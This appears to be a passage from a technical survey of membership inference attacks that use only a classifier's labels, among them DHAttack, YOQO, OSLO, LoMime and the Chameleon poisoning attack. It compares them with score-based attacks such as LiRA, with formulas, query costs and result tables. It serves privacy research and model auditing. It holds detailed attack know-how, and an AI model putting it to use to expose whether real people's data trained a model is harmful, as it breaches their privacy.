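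It is surprising that this works, because the shadow model has trained on neither the members nor the non-members in the test. Li and Zhang say that membership information transfers from the target to the shadow model. This probably happens because, where the target misclassifies a non-member, it also mislabels similar images, and the shadow model learns the same error from those labels.

If so, the transfer attack should do best when the attacker has many similar images, and the results fit this. On CIFAR-10, the attacker had 46,000 similar images, and the attack reached an AUC of 94% on the target trained on 100 images, compared with 81.5% for the gap attack. On face photographs of 19 people, the attacker had only 1,417 images, and the transfer attack barely improved on the gap attack.

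| Target model | Gap attack | Transfer attack | Boundary search |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 1,500 training images | 70.5% | 75.0% | 87.5% |
| Faces, 250 training images | 66.5% | 66.6% | 86.2% |

*AUC in Li and Zhang's experiments.*

More data does not always help much. In Li and Zhang's test on a CIFAR-100 target with 7,000 training images, raising the number of similar images from 5,000 to 42,000 increased the AUC only from about 78% to about 80%.

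The transfer attack takes fewer queries than boundary search when there are many candidates. The attacker queries the target once for each similar image and never has to submit the candidates. Testing 1,000 candidates with 46,000 similar images takes 46,000 queries, whereas boundary search, at 2,500 queries per candidate, would take 2.5 million. The transfer attack's queries are also all different, ordinary photographs, so a service that monitors for long runs of nearly identical images would not flag them. Boundary search is better for a single candidate or when similar images are scarce.

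### Easy non-members also lie far from the boundary

All the distance-based attacks have trouble with images that are easy to classify. Suppose an ordinary photograph of a ship at sea lies 0.5 from the boundary, though the network never trained on it. The network did train on a confusing picture of a ship half hidden behind a crane, which increased that picture's distance from 0.1 to 0.3. With any threshold low enough to identify the second image as a training image, the attack also wrongly identifies the first as one. The distance depends on both how typical an image is of its class and whether the network trained on it, and a single threshold cannot separate the two effects.

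A better search cannot remove this overlap. In *On the Difficulty of Membership Inference Attacks*, Rezaei and Liu (2020) gave the attacker full access to the network and the membership status of up to 80% of the images. They measured boundary distance using the network's internal gradients rather than directions estimated from labels. Among correctly classified images, members and non-members still had similar distances. An attack that used scores also separated them poorly, mistaking 65% of non-members for members on a CIFAR-100 network with 83% test accuracy.

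*Membership inference attack with relative decision boundary distance* shows how much of the attack's usual success comes from misclassified images. On a CIFAR-10 model with 50,000 training images, the AUC of boundary search fell from 69.8% to 62.9% when the test set contained only correctly classified images. With 5,000 training images, it fell from 82.2% to 72.7%. Distance therefore gives some information about whether a correctly classified image was in the training set, more than Rezaei and Liu's summary suggests.

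Very little of that information helps an attacker who wants to avoid false alarms. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the search found between 0.8% and 2.8% of the correctly classified members of three CIFAR-10 models, and between 0.2% and 1.2% for three CIFAR-100 models. Picking at random would find 1%. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the search found at most 0.4%, or two of the 500 members in the test. *OSLO* (2024) also lists low true-positive rates at low false-positive rates as a weakness of earlier label-only attacks, along with the large number of queries they need.

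Errors in the search add somewhat to the problem. HopSkipJump is guaranteed to converge only to a stationary point, which may be the nearest boundary point in one direction but not overall. The random start largely determines which class's region the search ends up in, and a different class may have been closer. In a test on 200 CIFAR-10 images, the standard search came within 10% of the shortest known distance for only 107. The same paper proposes starting one search from each class and regularly dropping the classes whose distance shrinks slowly, which did so for 199. These better distances raised the AUC on correctly classified images by less than one percentage point, so the overlap is a larger problem than the search errors.

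The paper's second proposal addresses the overlap by having the attacker also measure the boundary distance of four copies of the image, each shifted by one pixel, and subtract their average from the original's distance. The copies look almost the same as the original, so they should be about as easy to classify, but they were not in the training set. Any extra distance for the original therefore suggests that it was in the training set. With both changes, the AUC on correctly classified images rose from 62.9% to 71.5% on CIFAR-10, and the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 1% rose from 0.8% to 4.0%. On CIFAR-100, the true-positive rate rose from 1.0% to 2.4%.

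This requires measuring five images instead of one. It also assumes that the developer did not train on shifted copies. If they did, the copies are effectively members too, and subtracting their distance may remove the difference the attacker is looking for.

### Counting rounds instead of measuring distance

In *Privacy Leaks by Adversaries*, Xue, Sun and colleagues (2025) also start from the observation that members and non-members can lie at similar distances. They propose counting the rounds the search needs to produce a suitable adversarial example and calling the image a member if the count exceeds a threshold. When the attacker sees only labels, they use HopSkipJump for the search. The attacker needs no similar data or shadow model, but would still have to find a threshold, which Xue and colleagues treat as given in advance.

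The count had a higher AUC than boundary distance on nine of twelve models, which covered four architectures on each of three image datasets. The largest improvement was from 66.5% to 69.3%, on a CIFAR-10 network, and the two methods were within one percentage point of each other on nine of the twelve models. Such small differences are to be expected if the count and the distance mostly reflect the same thing, since an image far from the boundary tends to need a longer search. The paper's introduction says members have higher counts because they are closer to the boundary, which contradicts both Li and Zhang's measurements and the paper's own use of large distances as a sign of membership.

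The count also depends on when the search stops. HopSkipJump begins with an image that is already mislabelled, so the number of rounds is meaningful only if the attacker fixes how small the alteration must become. Xue and colleagues don't state this limit for the label-only case. They allow up to 100 rounds. A search that used them all would take about 67,000 queries at the standard settings, more than 25 times the number at which the earlier boundary attacks levelled off.

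## Finding members with few queries and few false positives

Boundary search takes thousands of queries per image and finds hardly any members unless the attacker tolerates many false positives. *Chameleon* (Chaudhari, Severi and colleagues, 2023) tested a stronger version with full access to the network's weights. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, this version found 0.08% of the members on CIFAR-10 and 0.02% on CIFAR-100, less than the 0.1% that picking images at random would find.

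An attacker can't fix the first problem by stopping the search early. Li and colleagues measured the boundary distance of a few images on a CIFAR-10 network. After 500 queries, the search put one member at 0.426 and one non-member at 0.570, which is the wrong order. The order was right only after 1,000 queries, with the member at 0.490 and the non-member at 0.109. Long searches are also conspicuous, because most of their inputs lie near the boundary, where the model is unsure. In *You Only Query Once*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2024) compared the model's top confidence scores on such inputs with those on ordinary images. The distributions of these scores, which the model's owner can see but the attacker can't, differed clearly.

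The second fault comes from using one threshold for all images, since an easy non-member can lie farther from the boundary than a hard member. Several later attacks instead use shadow models to estimate how the model would treat each image if it had never trained on it.

### DHAttack

Li and colleagues presented DHAttack at the USENIX Security conference in August 2025. It measures distance in only one direction, towards a plain white image, and compares the result with the same measurement on shadow models.

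1. The attacker submits a collection of similar images to the target and replaces their true labels with the predicted ones. The main experiments used 20,000 images.
2. The attacker trains 256 shadow models on these relabelled images, which must not include the candidate.
3. The attacker moves the candidate $x$ towards the white image $w$ in $K$ equal steps, usually 30. After $i$ steps the image is
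$$x_i = x + \frac{i}{K}(w - x).$$
The count $d$ is the first step at which a model no longer returns the candidate's true label. If that never happens, $d = K$.
4. The attacker finds this count on every shadow model and fits a Gaussian to the results, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$.
5. The attacker finds the count on the target and computes the score $\Phi\left(\frac{d-\mu}{\sigma}\right)$, where $\Phi$ is the same normal probability as in the noise attack.

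A score near 1 means that the label survived more steps than it would on almost any model that hadn't trained on the image.

Suppose an attacker with only five shadow models scores the two earlier pictures, a ship at sea (a non-member) and a ship half hidden behind a crane (a member). On the shadow models, the first picture changes label at steps 18, 19, 20, 21 and 22, so $\mu = 20$ and $\sigma \approx 1.41$. On the target it changes at step 21, which gives a score of $\Phi(0.71) \approx 0.76$. The second picture changes at steps 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 on the shadow models and at step 9 on the target, which gives a score of $\Phi(2.12) \approx 0.98$. The member therefore ranks first by score, although it would rank second by raw step count (9 against 21).

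The direction must be the same for the target and shadow models, but it doesn't have to be the shortest way to the boundary. Moving toward a white image works well because few photographs resemble one, so most lose their label on the way. A black image did about as well. Repeatedly halving the route, as boundary search does, would take fewer queries than going step by step, but the label can flip back and forth along the way and mislead such a search. Li and colleagues recommend 10 to 50 steps, because smaller steps detect more of these flips.

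### How many members DHAttack finds

Li and colleagues trained three types of network on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images each and tested the attacks on these training images (members) and 10,000 non-members. One competing attack, TrajectoryMIA, combines boundary search with losses that the attacker records while training a copy of the target. YOQO is Wu and colleagues' one-query attack.

| Attack | Queries per image | VGG-16 | ResNet-56 | MobileNetV2 |
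|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 100–1,000 | 0.17% | 0.14% | 0.15% |
| Boundary search | 6,500–11,000 | 0.19% | 0.17% | 0.18% |
| TrajectoryMIA | 1,000 | 0.34% | 0.14% | 0.17% |
| YOQO | 1 | 0.18% | 0.18% | 0.17% |
| DHAttack | 30–50 | 1.56% | 2.58% | 2.93% |

*Share of members found at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.*

On the VGG-16, DHAttack found 156 members with ten false alarms, while the best competing attack found 34. This difference hardly shows in average performance, where DHAttack's AUC of 71.9% was slightly below TrajectoryMIA's 73.0%. Comparing each image with itself mainly helps with the few images about which the attacker can be most confident.

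The exact percentages are less certain than they look. Li and colleagues report 2.93% for MobileNetV2 in their main comparison but 4.00% in two other experiments on the same architecture. With 10,000 non-members, the threshold depends on the ten that score highest, so differences of this size are unsurprising. They are too small to account for DHAttack's lead over the other attacks, but they could change the ranking of the three networks.

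All three networks were badly overfitted, with train-test gaps of 24 to 33 percentage points. When Li and colleagues trained MobileNetV2 on 30,000 images instead of 10,000, the gap fell from 32 to 17 points and the share of members found fell from 4.00% to 0.96%. They also attacked two traffic-sign classifiers with gaps of 8 and 7 points. DHAttack found 0.68% and 0.16% of members, while the other attacks found at most 0.14% and 0.12%. Its AUC of 56% to 57% was no better than theirs. These tests used only 1,500 members and 1,500 non-members, so DHAttack found about ten members in the first and two or three in the second. The first result suggests that the attack can identify a few members even when the gap is small, but the second could easily be chance.

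### What the 30 queries leave out

The queries per image don't include the 20,000 for relabelling. Testing $N$ candidates takes up to $20{,}000 + 30N$ queries in total, so a single candidate takes up to 20,030, far more than boundary search. With nine or more candidates, DHAttack needs fewer queries than a boundary search that uses 2,500 per candidate. With 1,000 candidates, it needs at most 50 queries per candidate. The relabelling queries are ordinary photographs, which the attacker can submit slowly during normal use.

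An attacker can even leave them out and train the shadow models on the true labels. On the VGG-16, this lowered the share of members found only from 1.56% to 1.38%. Using a single shadow model lowered the share more, to 0.32%, because the attacker can then only subtract that model's count from the target's. The same image can change label at quite different steps on two models that differ only through chance in training, so the attacker needs many models to estimate this spread. The benefit of adding models levelled off between 128 and 256.

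Similar images may be the hardest thing for an attacker to get. With 1,000 of them instead of 20,000, the share of members found on MobileNetV2 dropped from 4.00% to 0.25%. Li and colleagues got the best results with about twice as many images as the target had trained on, which few outsiders could collect for a rare disease. But the images don't have to come from exactly the same source, and the attack still found 0.86% of members on the VGG-16 with pictures of the same ten classes from another collection. It also found 1.23% on MobileNetV2 when the shadow models used the wrong architecture, VGG-16.

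Finally, the attacker must choose a threshold without knowing who the members are. Li and colleagues suggest scoring 200 images of random pixels and setting the threshold between the 95th and 100th percentiles of their scores, but 200 images are too few to estimate a false-positive rate of one in a thousand. The attacker can also use shadow models to set the threshold, but Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues cite earlier findings that even a mild mismatch between the shadow models and the target can shift the scores and raise the false-positive rate.

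### What an accusation is worth

Suppose an attacker runs DHAttack on 10,000 candidates with the VGG-16 figures, a true-positive rate of 1.56% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. If half the candidates are members, the attack flags 78 members and 5 non-members, so 94% of its accusations are right. If 1% are members, it flags one or two of the 100 members and about ten of the 9,900 non-members. Its precision is then

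$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.0156}{0.01 \times 0.0156 + 0.99 \times 0.001} \approx 13.6\%.$$

The best competing attack's 0.34% would give 77% and 3.3% in the same two cases. DHAttack is therefore an improvement, but when members are rare, most of the people it flags were not in the training set.

Suppose 1% of candidates are members and an attack still finds 1.56% of those members. For 95% of its accusations to be right, its false-positive rate can be no higher than 0.0008%, or one false alarm in about 120,000 non-members. A test with 10,000 non-members is too small to show whether an attack achieves that rate. A real attacker would do better to narrow down the candidates first, for instance to people known to have attended the clinic.

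### One query per image: YOQO

Adding one image to the training set pushes the decision boundary outwards a little around that image. This creates a small zone that a model labels correctly only if it trained on the image. Wu and colleagues call this zone the improvement area, and their attack, YOQO, tries to query the model with a single point inside it.

The attacker trains 16 pairs of shadow models. In each pair, one model trains without the candidate and the other trains on the same data plus the candidate. The attacker then starts a search for an input $a$ that the second group labels correctly and the first group does not, by minimising

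$$\alpha \sum_{i=1}^{16} \text{CE}\big(f_i^{\text{out}}(a),\, l'_i\big) + \sum_{i=1}^{16} \text{CE}\big(f_i^{\text{in}}(a),\, l\big).$$

Here $l$ is the candidate's true label, $l'_i$ is the label ranked second for the candidate by the $i$-th model trained without it, and CE is the cross-entropy, a loss that is small when a model assigns the stated label a high probability. The weight $\alpha$ balances the two aims. The attacker submits the resulting input to the target and calls the candidate a member if the predicted label is $l$.

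This version needs 16 new models for every candidate. An offline version reduces the computation by using only models trained without the candidate, which the attacker can reuse. It replaces the second sum with a penalty for moving far from the original image. On a CIFAR-10 network with 2,500 training images, the full version was right on 81.65% of the test images and the offline version on 79.19%. Boundary search with over 20,000 queries scored 81.38%, and the gap attack 67.85%. With 25,000 training images, the full version and boundary search again scored about the same, at about 75%.

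YOQO looks much worse in Li and colleagues' measurements, where it found only 0.17% to 0.18% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. This doesn't conflict with Wu and colleagues' results, because they measured average accuracy on 250 members and 250 non-members, too few to measure a false-positive rate of 0.1%. They also chose not to report the share of members found at a fixed low false-positive rate, arguing that an attack with a single yes-or-no answer has no threshold to adjust.

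An attacker can get a false-positive rate of 0.1% from such an attack only by picking a few of the flagged images at random, as with the gap attack. The published figures are consistent with this. If YOQO flagged 98% of members and 54% of non-members on the VGG-16, random picking would find 0.18% of members, and the AUC would be 72%, which is what Li and colleagues report. Together, the two papers show that YOQO matches boundary search on average with a tiny fraction of the queries, but shares its weakness at identifying members with few false positives.

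An attacker may be able to reduce false alarms by raising $\alpha$ before sending the query. When Wu and colleagues raised it, precision went up, but the share of members found went down. They tried values only up to 2.

### One query with an adjustable threshold: OSLO

*OSLO* uses this kind of control deliberately. The attacker alters the candidate image just enough that a model that never trained on it should mislabel it, then submits the altered image to the target model once. If the target still returns the true label, the attacker calls the candidate a member.

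The attacker needs two groups of shadow models, neither trained on the candidate. The attacker uses the first group to find the direction in which to change the pixels, and stops when the second group's confidence in the true label falls below a threshold $\tau$. A lower $\tau$ means a larger change, so fewer non-members keep their label and are mistaken for members. On a CIFAR-10 network, lowering $\tau$ from 0.1 to 0.001 reduced the false-positive rate from 3.0% to 0.2%, but also reduced the true-positive rate from 13.1% to 5.0%.

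The attack depends on tailoring the change to each image. When the researchers removed the second group and allowed every image the same maximum change of 16 brightness levels per pixel, the attack found 2.3% of members with a false-positive rate of 1.4%. Extra queries with smaller changes added little, because an image that keeps its label under the largest change usually keeps it under the smaller ones too.

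On CIFAR-100, OSLO found 6.7% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, while the best earlier attack in the comparison found 0.3%. It used 18 shadow models there and 12 on CIFAR-10, all with different architectures from the target's. That is far fewer than DHAttack's 256, but OSLO's false-positive rate was measured less precisely because the test had only 1,000 non-members. A rate of 0.1% is therefore a single image, and the underlying rate could be above 0.5%. On CIFAR-10 at $\tau = 0.001$, the result corresponds to flagging 50 members and two non-members. Precision is then 96% if half the candidates are members, but about 20% if 1% are.

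The threshold also depends on how well the shadow models imitate the target. In one test, the developer had trained the target to resist adversarial examples but the attacker had not trained the shadow models that way, and the false-positive rate at $\tau = 0.001$ jumped to 52.7%. An attacker can check for this with images that are certainly not members, but needs thousands of them to verify a rate of 0.1%.

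It is unclear whether OSLO or DHAttack is stronger. *OSLO* leaves YOQO out of its comparison because YOQO has no adjustable threshold, and Li and colleagues don't include OSLO in theirs. The targets also differ. OSLO's CIFAR-10 network was trained on 25,000 images and reached 82.6% test accuracy, while DHAttack's three were trained on 10,000 and reached 66% to 76%. OSLO's higher figures on a more accurate model are promising, but the attack should be tested on many more non-members.

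### Copying the model first: LoMime

An attacker with a long list of candidates can do nearly all the work without querying the target. In *LoMime*, Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026) first build a copy of the target from its predicted labels, then run boundary search on the copy, which they can query as often as they like. This resembles Li and Zhang's transfer attack, but LoMime chooses its queries more carefully and generates most of them.

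The attacker starts with similar records, about a tenth as many as in the training set, and trains a first copy of the target on the target's labels for them. In each round, the attacker makes many randomly altered versions of these records and keeps those the copy classifies with the least confidence. The attacker then selects a varied subset of these and narrows it to the records closest to points where the copy's labels still differ from the target's. The target labels the remaining records, and the attacker retrains the copy with them.

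Oksuz and colleagues tested the method only on tabular data and left images to future work. On shopping records, a copy made with a million queries agreed with the target on 96% of new records, and membership inference had an AUC of 86.5% on the copy, compared with 87.3% on the target. Boundary search would use a million queries to test 100 candidates at 10,000 queries each, or 400 candidates at 2,500 each. With more candidates than that, the copy needs fewer queries in total, because testing candidates on it takes no further queries to the target.

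Smaller query budgets worked badly on the two larger datasets. With 100,000 queries, the attack correctly judged membership for 68% of the shopping records and 71% of a set of hospital records. The targets had almost perfect training accuracy and test accuracies of about 65% and 51%, so the gap attack would score roughly 67% and 74% with one query per candidate. Copying the model is therefore worthwhile only if the copy is very good. Even with a million queries, the copy of the hospital model did worse than the original at the low false-positive rates needed for a reliable accusation.

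The formula in *LoMime* classifies a record as a member if it lies close to the boundary, but both Li and Zhang and Choquette-Choo and colleagues found that members tend to lie farther away. This is probably a mistake in the write-up, because the reported success rates make sense only if large distances indicate members. Anyone reproducing the attack should also check the direction of the test.

### Adding training data: Chameleon

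Some developers collect training images from the public web or from volunteers, so an attacker who already has the candidate image can add mislabeled copies of it before training starts. Adding data to influence a model is called poisoning. Chaudhari and colleagues' attack Chameleon uses it to make a chosen image's membership easier to detect.

Without poisoning, a model will often label an easy image correctly whether or not it was trained on that image. Adding a few wrongly labelled copies to the training set can make the label depend on whether the correctly labelled original is there too. If it is, it counteracts the copies and the model may still label the image correctly. Otherwise, the model mislabels it. With too many copies, the model mislabels the image either way, so the label doesn't show whether the original was in the training set.

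Chaudhari and colleagues describe this balance with a simplified model. Let $C$ be the number of classes, $k$ the number of wrongly labelled copies, and $m$ equal to 1 for a member and 0 for a non-member. Their formula for the chance of a correct label can be written as

$$\Pr[\text{correct}] = \frac{q^m}{q^m + q^k + C - 2},$$

where $q$ measures how strongly one training example pulls the model towards its label. Take ten classes and $q = 20$. With no copies, the model labels members correctly 69% of the time and non-members 10%. One copy lowers this to 42% and 3.4%, and two copies lower it to 4.7% and 0.2%. If the attacker allows a false-positive rate of 5%, the best possible true-positive rate is about 34% with no copies, 43% with one and 9% with two. The formula ignores everything the model learns from other images, which is why an unpoisoned non-member does no better than a random guess.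 Its use is to show why the right number of copies matters.

The number of wrongly labelled copies needed differs from image to image, so Chameleon finds it by experiment. The attacker trains eight shadow models without the candidate and adds one wrongly labelled copy at a time until their average confidence in the true label is at most 15%. After the developer has trained the target, the attacker submits 64 slightly altered versions of the candidate and counts the wrong labels, since few wrong labels suggest a member. The attacker chooses versions on which shadow models behave much as they do on the original, whether or not they trained on it.

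| Dataset | Boundary search | Chameleon | Average copies per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 0.04% | 3.1% | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.08% | 8.3% | 1.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.02% | 29.6% | 0.6 |

*Share of members found at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and copies that Chameleon added.*

The average for CIFAR-100 is below one because many images needed no copies. Poisoning lowered the target's test accuracy by less than two percentage points. On CIFAR-10, the adaptive method found 22.9% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%, while adding the same number of copies for every image found at most 8.1%.

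The attack can reuse the same shadow models for many candidates. Training the 80 models used in the stronger setting took about 107 minutes on one graphics card. Training only 16 took about 21 minutes, and the attack still found 15.8% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%.

Chameleon's figures apply only when outsiders can add to the training data. If a hospital trains only on its own scans, for example, outsiders can't add copies. Developers who accept outside images have to test for the attack before they train the final model, because nobody can poison a finished model.

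### Choosing an attack

Counting the queries for a whole investigation changes the order of these attacks more than counting the queries per image does. The table below gives totals for 1,000 candidates. Every attack in it except boundary search also requires some similar data.

| Attack | Queries to the target | Models to train | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary search | 2,500,000 | none or one | many false alarms |
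| DHAttack | 50,000 | 256 | many similar images |
| YOQO, offline version | 1,000 | 16 | no threshold for false alarms in its standard form |
| OSLO | 1,000 | 12–18 | small tests of false alarms |
| LoMime | up to 1,000,000 | one, in several rounds | tested only on tables |
| Chameleon | 64,000 | 16–80 | access to the training data |

An owner auditing a finished image classifier can query it as often as needed and usually has similar data, so it makes sense to run both DHAttack and OSLO, with as many untouched non-members as possible. An outsider with one candidate image and a limited number of queries would choose OSLO, or the gap attack if they cannot train any models.

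Hiding the label as well doesn't necessarily stop an attacker with physical access to the device. In *Power Side-Channel Membership Inference Attack on Embedded Machine Learning*, Sanjaya and Mishra (2026) measured the power that small chips drew while classifying an image. The attacker needs an identical chip to run shadow models on and must know the candidate's true label, but never sees the label the target model predicts. This attack worked better than a label-only attack in 11 of 16 combinations of model, dataset and chip.

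## Comparing label-only access with confidence scores

An attacker who sees confidence scores can run every attack described in the two preceding sections. They submit the same inputs, reduce each set of scores to the class with the highest one, and carry on as if the model had returned only that class. With equal queries, data and computing time, the best score-based attack therefore can't do worse than the best label-only attack. This holds at every false-positive rate $\alpha$:

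$$\text{TPR}^*_{\text{scores}}(\alpha) \ge \text{TPR}^*_{\text{labels}}(\alpha).$$

The star stands for the best attack that is possible, whether or not anyone has published it.

DHAttack moves the candidate image towards a white image and records the step at which the predicted label changes. An attacker with confidence scores can record the same step and also see how quickly confidence in the true label falls along the way, which might be where the extra information comes from. If the label never changes, a label-only attacker learns only that, while an attacker with scores can still compare the scores from every step.

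The inequality doesn't determine how large the advantage of confidence scores is. The advantage is zero for a classifier that always gives its chosen class a score of 1 and the others 0. In logistic regression, it disappears once the attacker has made enough queries to find the exact distance to the decision boundary, which gives the same information as the score. For deep networks, its size can only be measured by experiment.

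In some experiments, label-only attacks do as well as score-based attacks, or better. When a label-only attack does better by more than chance would explain, the score-based attack was weaker than it could have been, used fewer queries or less knowledge, or relied on scores that a defence had distorted.

### The ties of 2020

Choquette-Choo and colleagues compared their label-only attacks with a standard score-based attack on the same models. For the two image datasets, the label-only figures below come from boundary search. The other four datasets are tables of hospital stays (Texas), purchases, visited places (Location) and census records (Adult). For these, the attackers added random noise or flipped random entries.

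| Dataset | Training examples | Gap attack | Scores | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 30,000 | 83.5% | 88.1% | 88.0% |
| MNIST | 1,000 | 53.2% | 55.7% | 57.8% |
| Texas | 10,000 | 73.9% | 84.0% | 80.3% |
| Purchase | 10,000 | 67.1% | 86.1% | 87.4% |
| Location | 1,600 | 72.1% | 92.6% | 89.2% |
| Adult | 10,000 | 58.7% | 59.9% | 58.7% |

*Balanced accuracy of membership inference.*

The gap attack, which needs only one label per example, accounts for much of this success. On CIFAR-100, confidence scores add only 4.6 percentage points to the gap attack's result, and extra label queries add 4.5. On Texas, scores add 10.1 points and extra label queries add 6.4, a difference that is harder to see in the totals. On Adult, the label-only attack does no better than the gap attack.

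The score-based attack uses the model's scores for the candidate itself, whereas the label-only attack used about 2,500 queries per image, or 10,000 per table record. On CIFAR-100 in this test, the label-only attack therefore did about as well with thousands of labels as this score-based attack did with one set of scores.

That attack could also have been stronger. Choquette-Choo and colleagues' combined label-only attack, which also measures the boundary distance of shifted copies, reached 89.2% on CIFAR-100, 1.1 points above the score-based attack. But they did not give the score-based attacker the same shifted copies, and they expect that doing so would produce about the same result as the combined attack. Similarly, on models trained with shifted images, label-only attacks that submit shifted copies can beat a score-based attack that submits only the original. A defence that distorts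 the scores can give label-only attacks an even larger lead, but only over an attacker who keeps trusting the scores instead of reducing them to labels.

Four of the six models were also easy to attack. The gap attack's accuracy implies a train-test gap of 67 percentage points on CIFAR-100, 48 on Texas, 44 on Location and 34 on Purchase. Choquette-Choo and colleagues left larger training sets to later work. Their results show that hiding the scores doesn't protect a badly overfitted model, but provide little evidence about models that generalise well, since only the MNIST model had a gap below ten points.

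*MEMBERSHIP-DOCTOR* (He, Li and colleagues, 2022) is a larger comparison of nine attacks on image classifiers, covering four architectures and six datasets. As one would expect, the best attack trained a neural network on the full set of scores plus one bit indicating whether the predicted label was correct, while the worst, the gap attack, used only that bit. These classifiers also leaked heavily. On one CIFAR-100 network, an attack judged membership correctly for 98.2% of the images.

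### The likelihood-ratio attack

The score-based attacks in these early comparisons mostly applied one rule to all images, so they had the same trouble with easy non-members as boundary search did. Carlini and colleagues addressed this in 2021 with the likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA), which treats membership inference as a choice between the hypotheses that the target trained on a given image and that it didn't.

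The attacker trains many shadow models, some with the candidate and some without. For each one they take the confidence $p$ in the candidate's true label and compute

$$\phi = \ln\frac{p}{1-p},$$

which spreads out scores close to 1 and makes their distribution roughly Gaussian. The attacker fits one Gaussian to the values from models trained with the image and another to the values from models trained without it. They then compute $\phi$ on the target and divide its probability density under the first Gaussian by its density under the second. A high ratio suggests a member.

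Suppose the target's confidence is 99.3% for the ship at sea and 90% for the ship half hidden behind a crane, which makes $\phi$ about 5.0 and 2.2. For the ship at sea, the average $\phi$ is 6 on shadow models trained with the picture and 5 on those trained without it. For the hidden ship, the averages are 3 and 0. If all the standard deviations are 1, the likelihood ratio is about 0.6 for the ship at sea and about 8 for the hidden ship. The attack therefore rates the hidden ship as more likely to be a member, although the target is less confident about it.

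Neyman and Pearson proved that thresholding the likelihood ratio finds the most members at any given false-positive rate. Their result applies to the ratio between the two distributions of whole models, which nobody can compute. LiRA replaces each model with a single number and assumes these numbers follow a Gaussian distribution, so it may fall short of the best possible score-based attack. It still found about ten times as many members as earlier attacks at low false-positive rates. Carlini and colleagues left open whether label-only attacks could also succeed at those rates.

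A version of LiRA that needs less compute uses only shadow models trained without the candidate and measures how unusual the target model's confidence is compared with theirs. DHAttack does the same calculation but replaces the confidence with the number of steps needed to change the label. Comparing the two attacks is therefore a natural way to measure what the confidence scores add.

### Stronger score-based attacks

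LiRA needs many shadow models. Jebreel and colleagues cite a finding that with only two, it performs little better than guessing, while a later attack called RMIA works with one to four. RMIA compares the candidate image with other images from the same source, and *Hyperparameters in Score-Based Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) notes that RMIA matches LiRA when the attacker can train many models. A study that gave LiRA two shadow models and DHAttack 256 could easily find that labels beat scores, but only because of the difference in the number of models.

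Attacks also differ in whether the attacker can train shadow models after learning which images to test. In *Cascading and Proxy Membership Inference Attacks*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) call attackers who can do this adaptive and others non-adaptive, and propose an attack for each. The adaptive attack, CMIA, first picks the images most likely to be members, then trains new shadow models using these guesses. On MNIST, at a false-positive rate of 0.001%, this increased the share of members LiRA found more than fivefold.

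The non-adaptive attack, PMIA, has no shadow models trained on the candidate. It instead uses the shadow models' outputs on similar images from their own training sets to estimate what the target would output for the candidate if the candidate were a member.

*Imitative Membership Inference Attack* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack, IMIA, that gets better results with only ten models. IMIA trains each model to reproduce the target's scores on the attacker's own images, which shows how the target scores non-members. The attacker saves a copy of each model, then trains the model further on 100 images per class to see how its scores change on images it has trained on. The attacker classifies a candidate image as a member or non-member according to which group's average score is closer to the target's score for that image. Preparing and running the attack on CIFAR-10 took 6.7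 hours on one graphics card, compared with 142 hours for LiRA.

| Score-based attack | CIFAR-10, balanced accuracy | CIFAR-10, members found | CIFAR-100, balanced accuracy | CIFAR-100, members found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss threshold | 60.0% | 0.00% | 75.1% | 0.00% |
| LiRA | 58.1% | 0.94% | 67.4% | 2.71% |
| RMIA | 60.0% | 0.83% | 72.8% | 3.59% |
| PMIA | 60.1% | 1.84% | 77.6% | 5.01% |
| IMIA | 61.1% | 3.42% | 79.5% | 7.32% |

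*Non-adaptive attacks on ResNet-50 networks; members found at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.*

On CIFAR-10, IMIA finds 3.42% of members and a simple loss threshold finds none, even though IMIA's balanced accuracy is only about one percentage point higher. On CIFAR-100, LiRA finds 2.71% of members despite having a lower balanced accuracy than the loss threshold. A tie in balanced accuracy, like those of 2020, is therefore weak evidence of which attack can identify members reliably.

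The attacker's knowledge can matter more than the choice of attack. In the adaptive setting, LiRA found 18.0% of CIFAR-100 members at the same false-positive rate, almost seven times as many as in the non-adaptive setting. The adaptive attacker could train on the pool of images that contained the candidates, while the non-adaptive attacker had a separate pool. Comparing an adaptive label-only attack with a non-adaptive score-based one would mainly measure this difference in the attackers' knowledge.

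Du, Chen and colleagues ran no label-only attack on their own models, so their results don't show how much an attacker would lose without the scores. Label-only attacks on other models have produced figures close to IMIA's. DHAttack found 2.93% of members on one CIFAR-10 network at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and *OSLO* reports 6.7% on CIFAR-100. But these figures are hard to compare with IMIA's. DHAttack's targets were badly overfitted, whereas Du, Chen and colleagues trained theirs with several measures against overfitting. OSLO's figure comes from yet another model and a small test.

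### Both kinds of attack on the same models

Sanjaya and Mishra ran a score-based attack and a label-only attack on the same models, as baselines for their power-measurement attack. They trained a fully connected network and a convolutional network on 2,000 images from each of four datasets, including CINIC-10, a larger dataset related to CIFAR-10. The score-based attack trains a classifier on the confidence scores of four shadow models. The label-only attack is a version of DHAttack with 256 reference models. Both attacks use the same pool of 16,000 extra images.

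| Target model | AUC, scores | AUC, labels | Members found, scores | Members found, labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 65.8% | 52.8% | 1.6% | 3.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST, fully connected | 68.0% | 60.2% | 2.7% | 5.2% |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | 87.9% | 81.4% | 16.4% | 9.1% |
| CINIC-10, fully connected | 94.5% | 89.6% | 39.3% | 17.3% |
| MNIST, convolutional | 60.9% | 51.1% | 1.2% | 2.4% |
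| Fashion-MNIST, convolutional | 69.5% | 56.8% | 3.0% | 4.6% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 77.3% | 72.9% | 7.8% | 8.7% |
| CINIC-10, convolutional | 85.7% | 79.8% | 8.8% | 13.2% |

*Members found at a false-positive rate of 1%.*

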